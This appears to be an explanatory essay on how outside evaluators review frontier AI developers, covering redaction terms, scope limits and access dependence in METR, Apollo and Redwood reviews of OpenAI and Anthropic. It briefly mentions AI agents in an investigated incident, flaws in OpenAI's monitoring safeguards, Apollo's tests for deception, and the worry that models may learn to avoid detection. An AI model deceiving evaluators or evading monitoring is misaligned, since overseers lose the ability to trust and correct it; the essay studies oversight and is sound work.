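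These reasons all concern the contents of transcripts, so they rarely justify omitting how the transcripts were reviewed. An evaluator can write that two people read 60 of 900 transcripts, chosen at random, without revealing a pathogen, a test answer or a training method. The most likely exception is when the total number of transcripts would show how large a developer's training runs are, but even then the evaluator could usually report the share that people read.

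### Who controls what the public sees

When an outside evaluator works with a developer's private data, the two usually agree in advance on what the evaluator may publish. OpenAI described its terms in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran on a model after its release, but anything from before release was confidential or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared about such work in its system cards, its name for model reports.

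The terms of more recent reviews differ a good deal.

| Review | What the public gets | Terms for redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | A long report with thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning | OpenAI could remove anything non-public, but METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work and state whether important information was missing |
| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | A broad summary of a 61-page report | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so |
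| METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Both the original review and an updated one | An appendix to each version describes the review process and the differences between the two |
| Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Two planned reports | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

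METR stated at the top of the Hugging Face report that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR could not truthfully have published that statement if OpenAI had removed something important and the two had failed to agree on how to describe the gap. The statement therefore works as a signal even when METR can't reveal what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

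Readers have to trust METR's view of what is important, and the statement covers only redactions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such edits can improve a report, since the developer may know where it is unclear or wrong, but they can also make it gentler. Readers of the final version can't see which edits METR made.

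The pilot review had tighter terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort between 21 July and 11 August on devices that stayed at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two organizations couldn't independently disclose redactions, so readers couldn't infer from a missing notice that nothing had been redacted. They also hadn't verified OpenAI's statement that it had since fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, so readers have only the company's word for that. They disclosed the terms publicly and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

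METR was much more open about its review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It judged the evidence in the report inadequate and found, among other problems, that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR then updated its review to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. It published both reviews and recommended the original.

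If METR had published only the update, readers would have seen a review of a corrected document and might never have learned how the original fell short. Publishing both versions takes the evaluator almost no extra work, although it gives readers more to read and most will open only one. It would have shown readers of the Hugging Face report how OpenAI's comments changed the emphasis.

Unlike the other arrangements, Apollo's terms cover how it can use what OpenAI employees say. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the commentator thezvi quotes its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something or redacts it, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can still remove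 the evidence behind a conclusion, so a reader might see a serious finding with no supporting evidence, but would know why the evidence was missing.

### Dependence on access

Outside evaluators need the developer's permission for most of this work. Access matters more to METR than money: the $400,000 in credits it accepted for the Hugging Face investigation is small beside the roughly $71 million in funding commitments it reported in August 2026. METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It admits that this affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

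Few evaluators are as frank, and the Canadian post recommends this kind of disclosure in its advice on conflicts of interest. Even so, readers who know that the relationship influenced the report still can't tell which sentences it influenced.

A developer can also shape a review before it starts by limiting its scope. METR published its proposal for investigating AI incidents the day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI. Six of the seven questions in the agreement resembled ones in the proposal, and OpenAI had asked for the seventh. The agreement left out the questions about training and wider patterns, as well as whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR lists these omissions in its report, so readers at least know that it did not investigate those questions.

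The same thing happened with the assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's examination of one large training run was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce got six weeks and can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all after Altman's promise.

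A report's findings can have value even if its subject can redact it, choose its scope and decline to invite its writers back, though it is fair to object to calling such a report "independent". For example, OpenAI had reason to dislike much of what METR published about the Hugging Face attack. When METR complained that its data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied more, which made the report more accurate and more damaging to OpenAI.

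Some evidence also suggests that criticism does not end access. METR called the evidence in one part of Anthropic's February report inadequate, and it still reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November 2026. But this is one company, and an evaluator that expected to lose access might have softened its criticism in ways that nobody outside would notice.

Outside evaluators can't answer some questions without the developer's help. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. Testing a finished model before release can't determine whether it misbehaves less or is just better at avoiding detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

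A regulator may be able to get such access without an invitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Its powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A regulator with these powers has less reason to worry about being invited back. But the public would still depend on what the regulator chose to publish, and the regulator would have just as many transcripts to read.
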